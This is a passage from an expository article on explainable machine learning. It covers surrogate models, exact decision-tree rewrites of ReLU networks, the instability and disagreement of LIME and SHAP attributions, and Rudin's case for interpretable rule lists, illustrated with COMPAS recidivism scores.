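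Domingos (1998) applied the same idea to bagging, which trains many models on random samples of the data and combines their predictions by vote. The combined prediction is more accurate than a single model's, but dozens of rule sets are too many for a reader to follow at once. Domingos generated many new examples, labelled them with the ensemble's predictions, added the original data and trained one rule set on all of it. Across 26 datasets, this rule set kept on average 60% of the accuracy that bagging had gained over a rule set learned directly from the original data, and was typically two to six times as complex as that simpler rule set. Changing the number of generated examples traded accuracy against length.

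### Rewriting a network exactly as a tree

This loss can sometimes be avoided. For ensembles of trees, *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* describes a "born-again trees" algorithm that finds the smallest single tree with the same output as the ensemble on every input. ReLU networks can also be converted into exactly equivalent trees. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) starts with a single neuron. A ReLU outputs either zero or the neuron's sum, so the neuron can be replaced with a yes-or-no question about whether the sum is positive and a linear formula for each answer.

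Suppose a network scores loan applicants on income and debt, both in units of €10,000, and has two hidden neurons. The first computes ReLU(income − debt) and the second ReLU(income + debt − 6). The score is twice the first activation minus the second. The equivalent decision tree applies two tests to each applicant and has four leaves.

| Is income above debt? | Do income and debt total more than 6? | Score |
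|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0 |
| Yes | No | 2 × income − 2 × debt |
| No | Yes | 6 − income − debt |
| Yes | Yes | income − 3 × debt + 6 |

For an applicant with an income of 5 and a debt of 2, the activations are 3 and 1, so the network's score is 2 × 3 − 1 = 5. The last row of the table gives the same score, 5 − 6 + 6 = 5. The tree also shows, in the third row, that extra income lowers the score when debt is at least as large as income and the two total more than 6, which a single weight for income would hide.

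In a deeper network, the inputs to a second-layer neuron depend on which first-layer neurons are on, so the tree's test for that neuron has different weights on different branches. On any one branch the on/off pattern is fixed, so the whole network reduces to a product of matrices. With two hidden layers this is W₂A₂W₁A₁W₀, where each W holds a layer's weights (and biases) and each A has a 1 for every neuron that is on and a 0 for every neuron that is off. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that every feedforward ReLU network has an exactly equivalent tree of this kind, but notes that finding and storing all the branches remains difficult.

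Lee and Jaakkola (2019) point out in *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks* that *M* neurons are enough to represent a tree with 2^*M* leaves, so each extra neuron can double the number of leaves. A tree for 12 neurons can have 4,096 leaves, and one for 96 neurons can have about 8 × 10²⁸. Many of these leaves may be unreachable. With two inputs and one hidden layer, each neuron corresponds to a straight line across the plane, and 12 lines cut a plane into at most 79 regions, so inputs can reach at most 79 of the 4,096 leaves. Schlüter (2025) removes unreachable paths, which shrinks the tree without changing its output on any input.

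Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, prune much more heavily. Their algorithm, RENTT, runs a dataset through the network, records which on/off patterns occur, and builds branches only for those. The tree therefore never has more leaves than the dataset has examples. Extrapolating from smaller networks, they estimate that converting a network with 10,000 hidden neurons would take 3 to 30 minutes and 31 to 630 gigabytes of memory. An earlier exact algorithm would take 6 × 10⁴⁹ years by the same extrapolation.

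The tree's outputs equal the network's, up to rounding error, on the data used to build the tree. But a new input can activate a combination of neurons that never occurred in that data. The tree has no branch for such an input until someone uses the original network to add one.

The trees are also hard to read. Every question uses all the features at once, and Monke and colleagues concede that the trees are too complex to understand directly. They report two numbers for each feature instead: its coefficient in the leaf's formula, which they call the effect, and its contribution, calculated as for any linear model. For the applicant above, income has an effect of 1 and a contribution of 5, while debt has an effect of −3 and a contribution of −6. Adding the two contributions to the constant, 6, gives the score of 5.

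Monke and colleagues call these numbers the ground truth and compare other attribution methods with them. On real datasets, the local scores from LIME (a simple model fitted around one prediction) and SHAP (an estimate of Shapley values) differed from RENTT's by 150% to 10,400%. They conclude that these methods fail to capture the true importance of features. RENTT's coefficients are exact, but the contributions depend on a choice of baseline. An applicant with no debt gets a contribution of zero for debt, because any coefficient times zero is zero. SHAP compares the applicant with the average, so it could give the absence of debt as the main reason for approval. Both results can be correct, because they use different baselines. On the two simple functions used as a check, SHAP agreed with RENTT apart from a constant offset, which suggests that much of the disagreement elsewhere may also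 come from the baseline.

RENTT is exact only for piecewise-linear activation functions such as ReLU, and so far its code handles only fully connected networks. In experiments, Monke and colleagues noticed that some networks used a single on/off pattern for the whole dataset. The tree for each of these networks reduced to one linear formula, so the network was more complicated than the task required.

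### How much of a network a linear model can match

Few networks are exactly linear, but many are nearly so. In *Faithful to What?*, Jackson Eshbaugh proposes a linearity score to measure how nearly. It takes the linear model *g* that best fits the outputs of the network *f* and computes

λ(*f*) = 1 − E[(*f*(x) − *g*(x))²] / Var(*f*(x))

The numerator is the average squared difference between the two models' outputs, and the denominator is the variance of the network's outputs. A score of 1 means the linear model reproduces the network perfectly, and a score near 0 means it does no better than always predicting the network's average output. This is the usual R² statistic, with the network's outputs in place of the true values.

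Eshbaugh first checked the score on an artificial curve, *x* · sin(*x*) between −4 and 4, with some noise. The network fitted it well, with an R² of 0.98 on the true values, but the linearity score was −0.01. The curve is symmetrical around zero, so any slope that improves a straight line's fit on one side worsens it equally on the other.

On a dataset of medical insurance costs, the linearity score was 0.92, so a linear surrogate matched the network closely. However, the surrogate predicted the actual costs less accurately than a linear model trained directly on the data. Its R² was 0.67, compared with 0.78 for that model and 0.87 for the network.

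Part of this loss is unavoidable, because no linear surrogate can beat the best linear model of the data. It therefore can't capture the improvement from 0.78 to 0.87 that justified using a network, which lies in the 8% of the network's variance that the surrogate misses. The further fall to 0.67 is odd. If both linear models are least-squares fits to the same population, a difference of 0.11 requires the network's errors to follow a linear trend, and correcting it would raise the network's R² from 0.87 to 0.98. Training is unlikely to leave such a large and easy improvement unmade. Some of the fall therefore probably comes from how Eshbaugh fitted the surrogate, or from chance variation in the test data.

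Eshbaugh's third test used California house prices. Eshbaugh trained the models on the middle 80% of the income range, then tested them on the two ends as well.

| Income group | Linearity score | Network's error | Surrogate's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle 80% | about 0.65 | 0.519 | 0.718 |
| Bottom 10% | 0.289 | 0.548 | 0.676 |
| Top 10% | about 0.65 | 0.927 | 0.841 |

The surrogate matched the network equally well in the middle and top groups, but it predicted prices worse than the network in the middle group and better in the top group. The better predictions don't help explain why the network does badly on the top group, because a good explanation of the network should reproduce its mistakes. Eshbaugh interprets the low score in the bottom group as a sign that the network is highly non-linear there. The score could also be low because its formula divides by the variance of the network's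 outputs, so the same gap between the models produces a lower score where the network's predictions are all similar.

### Simplified models on new kinds of data

A surrogate that is slightly wrong overall can be badly wrong on a small group of cases, and its fidelity then depends on how common that group is. Li (2026) formalizes this as a theorem in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*. Suppose the average losses of the explanation and the underlying model differ by at most ε over the usual data, but in one group the explanation's loss is higher than the model's by δ. If a fraction *w* of the usual data is replaced by cases from that group, the explanation's average loss exceeds the model's by at least *w*δ − ε. With δ = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, replacing a tenth of the data gives a gap of at least 0.04. The theorem guarantees that a damaging shift exists for any explanation with such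 a group, but not that the shift will happen in practice.

*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) looked for such failures in transformers, the networks behind today's language models. A transformer's attention weights come from a smooth function, so the exact conversion to a tree doesn't apply. Friedman and colleagues simplified one part of the transformer itself instead of training a second model. Researchers often do this to see what that part computes.

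Friedman and colleagues trained small two-layer transformers to predict closing brackets in strings of nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket and up to ten levels of nesting. A closing bracket has to match the most recent bracket still open. The second layer finds that open bracket through attention, by comparing a list of 32 numbers for the current position with a similar list for each earlier position. The researchers compressed these lists to the few directions in which they varied most across 1,000 training strings.

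A simplified model with only four directions left matched the original transformer's predictions on nearly 100% of strings whose nesting pattern had occurred in training. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. On strings nested more deeply than any in training, a version with eight directions failed at depths 11 and 12, where the original often succeeded. Someone who studied only the simplified models would have underestimated what the transformer could do.

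Another simplification put all the attention on the single highest-scoring bracket instead of spreading it over several. It matched the original on new patterns but erred in the opposite direction on deeper nesting, where it did slightly better and so would have hidden some of the original's mistakes.

Larger transformers trained to predict the next character of Java code showed a similar gap. Friedman and colleagues simplified one attention head (an attention unit within a layer) at a time, and the simplified models agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. Deeper nesting in the Java code did not visibly affect agreement, perhaps because in real code the surrounding text also helps to predict a bracket. The gap between languages was widest where the model had to close a bracket or repeat an earlier name exactly. For one head that seems to copy earlier words,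 agreement on repeated names was 75% on Java and as low as 61% on the other languages.

Friedman and colleagues suggest two causes of the gap. One is that the 1,000 training strings contained no examples of the new cases, so a more varied sample might have narrowed it. The other is that a feature can matter a great deal for new cases but account for little of the variation in the activations, so a method that keeps only the largest directions will discard it. In the bracket models, the compressed lists seemed to preserve whether a depth was odd or even but lose finer distinctions. The part that the insurance surrogate missed was also small in variance but contained the network's whole advantage. Friedman and colleagues studied small models and simplified only one component at a time. They suspect that simplifying several together could widen the gaps.

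Later work shows that models can agree on familiar data while following different rules. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. Each training string either had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and was properly nested, or failed both tests, so counting the brackets and checking the nesting gave the same answers. All 270 models reached at least 99% accuracy. The researchers then tested them on strings such as "())(", which has equal numbers but is not properly nested. Some models followed the counting rule, some followed the nesting rule, and a few relied only on whether the first bracket was an opening one. On strings like those in the training data, a surrogate that counted brackets would have had nearly perfect fidelity to all 270 models.

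Some models had attention heads that detected where nesting broke down, and these models usually followed the nesting rule on new strings. The heads therefore helped predict how a model would behave, but they did not always cause that behavior. When the researchers disabled such heads, they found that some had been suppressing the nesting rule rather than supporting it.

Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, found a related problem in tools that describe a language model's activations as sums of learned features. On new kinds of text, the activations vary in directions that the learned features don't cover well. They realigned the features using about 2,000 activations from the new text, which took less than three seconds. To test the result, they replaced the model's activations with the tool's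 reconstruction and measured the change in the model's prediction loss. On prompts designed to induce false statements, realignment cut this change from 0.047 to 0.001 for GPT-2, but only from 0.035 to 0.028 for the larger Pythia-1.4B. Realignment requires a sample of the new text, so it can't correct for a shift that nobody has noticed.

### Comparing the reasons as well as the outputs

Measuring fidelity can't distinguish between the rules in the bracket models or between the features in the loan example, because they coincide in the available data. Comparing attributions, the extra check that DFKI describes, sometimes can. In the loan example, the network's top feature is postcode and the surrogate's is income, so their top features don't overlap.

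That result depends on the attribution method. The version of the Shapley value that breaks correlations, which Chen and colleagues tested on loans, gives all the credit to postcode for the network and to income for the surrogate. The version that preserves correlations would divide the credit equally between the two features for both models, because either feature can be inferred from the other in the bank's records. The attributions would then overlap perfectly, and the surrogate would pass the test despite using a different feature from the network.

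A mismatch in attributions can also be less serious than it looks. Li simulated 10,000 credit scores from a known formula with four features and trained several kinds of model on them, all with low error. In the formula, credit utilisation matters slightly more than past delinquencies (25.0 against 24.0). A random forest preserved that order (24.0 against 22.4), but a convolutional network reversed it (22.6 against 25.4). When features matter about equally, a different ranking is weak evidence that a surrogate works differently from the network. *Surrogate Fidelity* finds that even language models with similar mechanisms can have different attributions.

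DFKI also describes comparing the two models' counterfactuals. The surrogate would accept a refused applicant in postcode B if their income were higher, whereas the network would accept them if their address were in postcode A.

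## LIME: a simple model fitted around one prediction

A straight line failed completely on Eshbaugh's test curve, *x* · sin(*x*), but any short enough piece of that curve is nearly straight, so a line fits it well. A local surrogate relies on this by approximating a network only near one input, so it can stay simple even when no simple model could approximate the whole network.

Nugent and Cunningham (2005), in *A Case-Based Explanation System for Black-Box Systems*, applied the idea to a network that predicts the alcohol level in a drinker's blood. This level rises, peaks and then falls, so no single weight for time can describe the whole curve. To explain one prediction, they altered the case one feature at a time, had the network predict each altered case, and fitted a linear model to the results, giving the most weight to the cases most similar to the original. Without that weighting,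 cases on the far side of the peak would tilt the line away from the curve's slope at the original case. For a man who had drunk nothing, only the amount of alcohol had any effect in the local model, which is correct because body weight makes no difference when there is no alcohol in the blood. They then used the local weights to retrieve a similar past case, as in other twin-systems.

### The algorithm

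In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) showed users the local model itself instead of a past case. They called the method LIME, for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. "Model-agnostic" means that the method needs only the network's outputs. LIME first divides the input into parts that people recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of similar pixels in a picture.

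1. LIME makes altered copies of the input by removing parts at random. It deletes words from a text and greys out patches of a picture.
2. It runs every copy through the network and records the output for the class it is explaining.
3. It gives each copy a weight that shrinks with distance from the original.
4. It selects at most *K* parts using Lasso, a form of regression that sets most coefficients to zero, and fits a linear model to those parts by weighted least squares. The coefficients are the explanation.

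Formally, LIME looks for the model *g* that minimises

L(*f*, *g*, π) + Ω(*g*), where L = Σ π(*z*) · (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z′*))² and π(*z*) = exp(−D(*x*, *z*)² / σ²)

- *f* is the network, and *x* is the input whose prediction needs explaining.
- *z* is an altered copy of *x*, and *z′* is the same copy written as a list of ones and zeros that records which parts are present.
- D is a measure of distance, and π(*z*) is the resulting closeness weight.
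- σ is the width of the neighbourhood. A larger σ lets more distant copies count.
- Ω measures complexity. Here it is zero for a model with up to *K* non-zero coefficients and infinite for any other.

Apart from the closeness weight, this is the formula for a global surrogate. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge two limits. If a network is strongly non-linear even close to the input, no linear model will describe it there. The chosen parts may also be unable to express the reason for a prediction. For instance, if a network classifies sepia photographs as "retro", no list of patches can explain why.

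### How the width can reverse an explanation

Suppose a network predicts blood alcohol, in milligrams per 100 millilitres, from the units of alcohol drunk and the hours since the first drink. It predicts 48 for someone who has drunk four units and started two hours ago. LIME changes the values of numerical features like these instead of deleting them. A real run would use hundreds or thousands of random samples, but six invented ones are enough to show the effect.

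| Units | Hours | Network's prediction | Closeness weight, σ = 1 | Closeness weight, σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 (the query) | 48 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.0183 | 0.368 |
| 4 | 1 | 50 | 0.368 | 0.779 |
| 4 | 3 | 40 | 0.368 | 0.779 |
| 4 | 4 | 32 | 0.0183 | 0.368 |
| 3 | 2 | 36 | 0.368 | 0.779 |
| 5 | 2 | 60 | 0.368 | 0.779 |

The samples lie in matching pairs on either side of the query, which makes the least-squares coefficient for hours easy to calculate. With σ = 1 it is

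(0.368 × (40 − 50) + 0.0183 × 2 × (32 − 0)) / (2 × 0.368 + 8 × 0.0183) = −2.8

With σ = 2, the same calculation gives +3.5. The coefficient for units is 12 at both widths. So each extra hour lowers the alcohol level in the narrow explanation but raises it in the wide one.

A driver who wants to know whether to wait another hour needs the narrow fit, because the wide fit mixes in the steep rise during the first hour. The wide fit also matches the network less well, with a weighted R² of 0.26 compared with 0.65 for the narrow fit. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest showing users an estimate of how well the simple model matches the network, which here would warn them about the wide fit.

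A narrower neighbourhood, however, gives more distant samples almost no weight, so the fit depends on fewer samples and varies more from run to run. *OptiLIME* (2020) therefore searches for a width that balances fidelity against stability.

### Kernel SHAP

Kernel SHAP, introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), keeps the linear fit but replaces the closeness weight. With *M* features, a sample that keeps *s* of them gets the weight (*M* − 1) / (C · *s* · (*M* − *s*)), where C is the number of ways to choose *s* features out of *M*. With four features, the weight is 0.25 for samples that keep one or three and 0.125 for those that keep two. Samples that keep none or all have infinite weight, which forces the linear model to match the network exactly on both. This weighting has no width to choose. If the fit includes every possible sample,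 the coefficients are Shapley values. Each one is the average change in the output when a feature's actual value replaces an unknown one, over every order in which the values could be filled in. They add up to the difference between this prediction and the average prediction. A Kernel SHAP score therefore measures how far a feature's value has moved the prediction away from the average, whereas the LIME coefficient for hours is a slope. In practice the method uses only some of the possible samples, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that its correctness also depends on how it fills in the unknown values.

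### Tests with known answers

Ribeiro and colleagues first tested LIME on models they could read. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees to classify book and DVD reviews, limiting each model to ten words for any one review. LIME's explanations included over 90% of those words on average. The test was fairly easy, both because it checked only which words mattered and because a linear explanation is close to the right form for logistic regression.

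They also trained a deliberately bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, two of them wrong. Before seeing LIME's explanations, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

LIME also exposed an accidental flaw. A classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism was right on 94% of test posts. LIME's explanations showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which is unrelated to religion but appeared almost only in the atheism posts. On web pages about the same two subjects, the classifier was right only 57.3% of the time. Each of these flaws involved a few strong cues. LIME's explanations are less dependable when a network combines many weak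 cues.

### Different answers from repeated runs

LIME chooses its samples at random, so a second run on the same prediction can give different coefficients. In *S-LIME*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) ran LIME 100 times on one case from a breast-cancer dataset with 30 features. Each run used 1,000 samples and selected five features, but only three features appeared in every run.

The results were much worse for a network that predicts sepsis from hospital records. LIME had to choose from 600 features, 25 measurements for each of 24 hours. Zhou and colleagues measured the overlap between two runs as the number of features in both lists divided by the number in either, so two lists of five that share two features have an overlap of 0.25. For the two patients they tested, the five-feature lists had average overlaps of 0.26 and 0.18.

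More samples make the explanations more consistent, and S-LIME estimates how many it needs. Before adding a feature to the explanation, it tests whether the leading candidate is far enough ahead of the runner-up to stay ahead in a fresh sample. If not, it draws more samples and starts again. With up to 100,000 samples allowed, the overlaps rose to 1.00 and 0.78. This can be slow because most of the time goes to running the network, and *BayLIME* (2020) warns that using fewer queries to save time makes the inconsistency worse. Zhou and colleagues also doubt that a linear model with a few features suits this network. If it doesn't, S-LIME would return the same poor description each time.

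Random variation can hide real changes too. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) measured how far the score for age moved when a model received age in a different form, and compared this shift with the noise, which is how far the score moved when nothing had changed. Kernel SHAP's shift was larger than its own noise in all six conditions, but LIME's was larger in only two, measured on the raw scores.

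### Samples that could never occur

The wide fit in the blood-alcohol example has another fault. Its positive coefficient for hours depends on an impossible sample, a person who has already drunk four units at zero hours, the moment of the first drink. Without this sample, the coefficient at σ = 2 would be −6.1 instead of +3.5.

Like TREPAN, LIME creates impossible cases because it varies each feature separately, and common versions of SHAP do the same. Lundberg and Lee suggest simplifying the calculation by assuming that features are independent, but *Feature-Function Curvature Analysis* (2025) notes that this assumption can produce misleading attributions when features are correlated. A fidelity score may not reveal the problem, since it usually also counts agreement on the impossible cases.

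DLIME, one of the proposed repairs, uses only real records. It groups the training data into clusters and fits a linear model to the cluster nearest the input, which also removes the randomness. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, 2026) compared it with ordinary LIME on eight datasets. DLIME gave identical explanations on every run, but its R² with the black box averaged 0.48, compared with 0.51 for ordinary LIME. *OptiLIME* identifies the scarcity of real records near some inputs as a likely weakness of DLIME. Other repairs draw new samples that follow the patterns in the data, or train the network so that a missing feature is a familiar input.

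### When methods disagree

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four methods based on gradients, which measure how fast the output changes with each input. They used enough samples that random variation was unlikely to cause large differences. One of their networks used seven features to predict whether a defendant would be rated at high risk of reoffending. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two rankings of the features were negatively correlated for several defendants.

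Agreement was worse on news articles. For most pairs of methods, fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words were the same word in the same position. On photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when both scored the same large patches, but two gradient methods that scored individual pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

Of the 25 data scientists Krishna and colleagues interviewed, 21 had encountered such disagreements in their work. In 86% of responses to a separate survey, participants either settled the disagreements arbitrarily, such as by always using a favourite method, or had no way to settle them. Krishna and colleagues also mention that people can deliberately make these explanations misleading.

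A common reply is that the methods measure different things, so their scores can differ without either being wrong. Of the 25 data scientists, 24 thought the raw scores couldn't be compared directly. But they still expected the methods to agree on which features mattered most and in which direction. Knowing why two lists of features differ also doesn't settle which to use for a given decision.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead proposes training the network so that explanation methods agree on it, with a setting that adjusts how much they disagree. This may produce a network that is easier to explain, but it can't show which method was right about the original network, and methods that agree can still make the same error.

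### What the scores cannot reveal

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, proved that some attribution methods can do no better than random guessing when people use the scores to infer how a model behaves. The result depends on three assumptions:

- The method is complete, meaning that its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output over a set of reference inputs.
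- The method is linear, so if one model is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of theirs.
- The model belongs to a class that is at least moderately rich. Neural networks easily satisfy this condition.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients, one of the gradient methods in Krishna's comparison, are both complete and linear. The theorem doesn't apply to LIME, which isn't complete because its coefficients don't have to add up to that difference.

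Completeness can hide a model's behaviour, as an invented example shows. Two networks predict blood alcohol from hours alone, and the reference inputs are the five times listed in the table.

| Hours | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0 | 50 | 48 | 40 | 32 | 34 |
| Network B | 20 | 40 | 48 | 50 | 12 | 34 |

At two hours, both networks predict 48. With only one feature, a complete method must assign it the whole difference from the average prediction, so the score for hours is 48 − 34 = +14 for both. Yet an extra hour lowers A's prediction and raises B's, and nobody could tell which from the score. The third assumption matters because a flexible network can take any shape outside the neighborhood of two hours, so its average need not determine its slope there. A straight line has the same slope everywhere, so at three hours, one hour later than the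 average reference time, its score would equal its slope. Linearity extends the argument to models that add up a separate function of each feature.

The theorem is about what can happen, so it doesn't imply that SHAP misleads on every network. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what you want to know and then querying the model directly. Here one query at three hours is enough, since A returns 40 and B returns 50.

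*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are correlated, no ranking can be faithful to each network, stay the same across equally accurate networks, and put every pair of features in order. For example, of two equally accurate networks trained on the loan records, one could rely on income and the other on postcode. A ranking that always puts income first is unfaithful to the second network, while a ranking that is faithful to both has to change between them. Averaging the scores over many networks makes them more stable, but an applicant refused by one network needs to know what that network used.

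### A more flexible local model

Many fixes for LIME keep its linear model and change how it chooses or weights the samples. NDT-LIME, which Bouyahia and Kalogeratos published in March 2026, replaces the linear model. It first fits an ordinary decision tree to the samples around an input. It then converts the tree into a small neural network in which each yes-or-no split becomes a gradual transition, and adjusts all the splits together to match the black box more closely.

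The black box in their main experiments was a network with four hidden layers. They measured fidelity as the R² between the local model's predictions and the network's on the altered samples. The last column in the table below gives their results for GLIME, which still fits a linear model but draws its samples closer to the input.

| Dataset | LIME, linear | LIME, ordinary tree | NDT-LIME | GLIME |
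|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.527 | 0.686 | 0.785 | 0.825 |
| Iris flowers | 0.554 | 0.777 | 0.860 | 0.640 |
| Wine | 0.321 | 0.395 | 0.518 | 0.420 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.243 | 0.440 | 0.577 | 0.510 |
| Forest cover | 0.362 | 0.556 | 0.632 | 0.590 |
| California house prices | 0.297 | 0.890 | 0.960 | 0.465 |
| Diabetes | 0.886 | 0.562 | 0.920 | 0.907 |
| Ames house prices | 0.865 | 0.506 | 0.713 | 0.913 |
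| **Mean** | **0.507** | **0.602** | **0.746** | **0.659** |

On four of the eight datasets, the linear model accounts for less than half of the variation in the network's output around the input. In neighbourhoods of the size LIME used, these networks were not close enough to linear for the model to fit well. NDT-LIME fits better than the linear model on seven datasets but worse on Ames house prices, and GLIME fits better than NDT-LIME on that dataset and on breast cancer. The figures for rival methods may not be exact, since Bouyahia and Kalogeratos describe S-LIME as adjusting the width of the neighbourhood, whereas Zhou's version adjusts the number of samples.

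NDT-LIME's explanations also vary more between runs. On handwritten digits, the average similarity between repeated explanations was 0.816, compared with 0.980 for the linear model. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos argue that this variation may increase the chance of finding a more faithful explanation, but someone who runs the method once cannot tell whether they found it.

The fidelity scores measure the whole tree, which users may not see. NDT-LIME can present its result as a list of feature weights, taken from the tree's slope at the input. This list again has one number per feature, so it may not fit as well as the tree does. NDT-LIME can also present rules, but the tree's splits are gradual, so each prediction blends several branches and no single rule fully accounts for it.

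## Short rule lists in place of a black box, or in front of one

NDT-LIME and the other repairs to LIME are meant to produce a surrogate that matches the black box more closely. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that this effort is misdirected for decisions such as bail and parole, and that people should instead use a model they can read. Rudin's main example is a score that uses a table of ages, past offences and questionnaire answers, and no deep network, to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Rudin extends the argument to deep networks because they too are functions that no human can follow, and because the steps of the argument apply to a surrogate of any model.

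1. If a surrogate matched the black box on every input, it could do the black box's job, and nobody would need the original.
2. A surrogate that falls short of this is wrong about some inputs.
3. People who can't tell whether an explanation is one of the wrong ones can't trust it, or the black box behind it.
4. An interpretable model supplies its own explanation, which describes what the model actually computes.
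5. So where an interpretable model is as accurate as the black box, high-stakes decisions should rely on the interpretable one.

The first step in Rudin's argument is true of outputs, but a model can match a network's outputs and still be unreadable, as the exact trees built from ReLU networks show. This doesn't undermine the conclusion, since an exact surrogate that people can read should replace the network.

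The third step is weaker than it looks. Rudin imagines a surrogate that agrees with the black box 90% of the time, so a tenth of its explanations are wrong. But anyone who can run both models on a case can see whether they disagree. Errors are harder to catch in the other 90% of cases, where the surrogate may reach the same answer for a different reason, as the income rule did in the loan example. Rudin considers these errors the more important problem.

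The fifth step depends on how often interpretable models are as accurate as black boxes. Rudin calls the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth for structured data with meaningful features, and criticises DARPA for illustrating it with a notional graph. In a project to predict failures in New York City's power grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpreting the results helped more than the choice of algorithm, because it led the team to correct the data. FICO's 2018 credit-scoring contest required entrants to build a black box and then explain it, but an interpretable model performed as well as the black boxes.

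### Three rules against COMPAS

COMPAS is a commercial risk score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. Its maker, Northpointe (now called equivant), keeps the formula secret. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, compared it with short rule lists produced by their algorithm, CORELS. This is one of the lists:

1. If the defendant is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
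2. Otherwise, if the defendant is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

A 22-year-old man with two prior offences meets the second rule. If he were 24 with the same record, he would meet none of the first three rules, and the prediction would change.

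CORELS looks for the list with the lowest score, which is the share of wrong predictions plus λ times the number of rules. With λ at 0.005 and 6,217 people in the training data, an extra rule has to correct at least 32 predictions to lower the score. Trying every possible list would take far too long, so CORELS discards whole families of lists at once. Suppose the best list so far scores 0.350, and the first two rules of another already misclassify 34.5% of people. Every list that begins with those two rules must score at least 0.345 + 2 × 0.005 = 0.355, so CORELS discards them all. When no lists are left to check, CORELS certifies that no other list made from the same candidate conditions scores better on the training data.

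The test used records of 6,907 defendants from Broward County, Florida. Angelino and colleagues split the records into ten parts and tested a list on each part after learning it from the other nine. The lists were right 66.5% of the time on average. COMPAS was right 66.0% of the time, counting a score of 5 or more out of 10 as predicting an arrest, a difference of about 35 people. Both results are modest. About 46% of the defendants faced a new charge within two years, so predicting "no arrest" for everyone would be right 54% of the time.

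Eight other algorithms, including random forests, did about as well. None was a neural network, and all received coarse features, such as age in bands, which left a more flexible model little extra detail to use. *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018) also matched COMPAS with a simple linear predictor. In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, equivant objects that the predictor's makers had probably developed and tested it on the same sample. Angelino's group tested on people left out of training, but those people came from the same county, so the result doesn't show how well the list would work elsewhere.

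The methods differed more when the task was to predict whether New York police would find a weapon on someone they had stopped. Logistic regression and two more complex methods found more of the weapons than CORELS did, but also wrongly flagged more people.

Rudin also argues that simple models are safer to use, because COMPAS needs more than 130 answers and clerks make typing errors. With a 1% error rate per answer, about 73% of forms with 130 answers would contain at least one mistake. According to equivant, however, the risk score has only six inputs, and most of the 137 questionnaire items assess a defendant's needs. Those six inputs may be summary scores, each drawn from several answers. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, accept that the score for violent crime depends on at most 26 of the items. With 26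 items and the same error rate, about 23% of forms would contain a mistake that could affect that score.

They don't recommend using the rule list in court either, but its advantage is that people can criticise it. For instance, anyone can see that it predicts an arrest for every man aged 18 to 20, including those with no prior offences.

### When an outside model stood in for COMPAS

The Broward records come from ProPublica, a news organisation that investigated COMPAS for racial bias. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* fitted a logistic regression to predict whether COMPAS rates someone as medium or high risk. Its inputs were race, age, sex, prior offences, the seriousness of the charge and whether the person later reoffended. With the other factors held fixed, black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to be rated medium or high risk. For a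 man aged 25 to 45 with no prior offences who was charged with a felony and did not reoffend, the coefficients imply about a 26% chance of that rating if he is black and 18% if he is white.

Rudin objects that ProPublica treated this regression, which is a surrogate, as if it were COMPAS. The regression shows that race helps to predict the scores, but not that COMPAS uses race, since race is correlated with age and criminal history in these data.

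In *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) tried to work out part of the COMPAS formula. Northpointe's guide for practitioners gives the violence score as a weighted sum with a fixed weight for age and no term for race. The lowest scores at each age, which should belong to people with no criminal record, would then fall on a straight line, but they fell on a curve. For the general score, each extra year lowered the minimum by 0.056 up to about age 33 but by only 0.021 after 50. Rudin and colleagues subtracted this curve and tried to predict what remained, with and without race. Adding race reduced the best model's typical error only from 0.520 to 0.506. They conclude that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after allowing for age and criminal history.

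Their own objection applies to this conclusion too, because a model without race could predict the scores well even if COMPAS used race or a close stand-in for it. They also had none of the 22 questionnaire items on work, education and drug use, and they acknowledge that only the designers of COMPAS can check their hypotheses.

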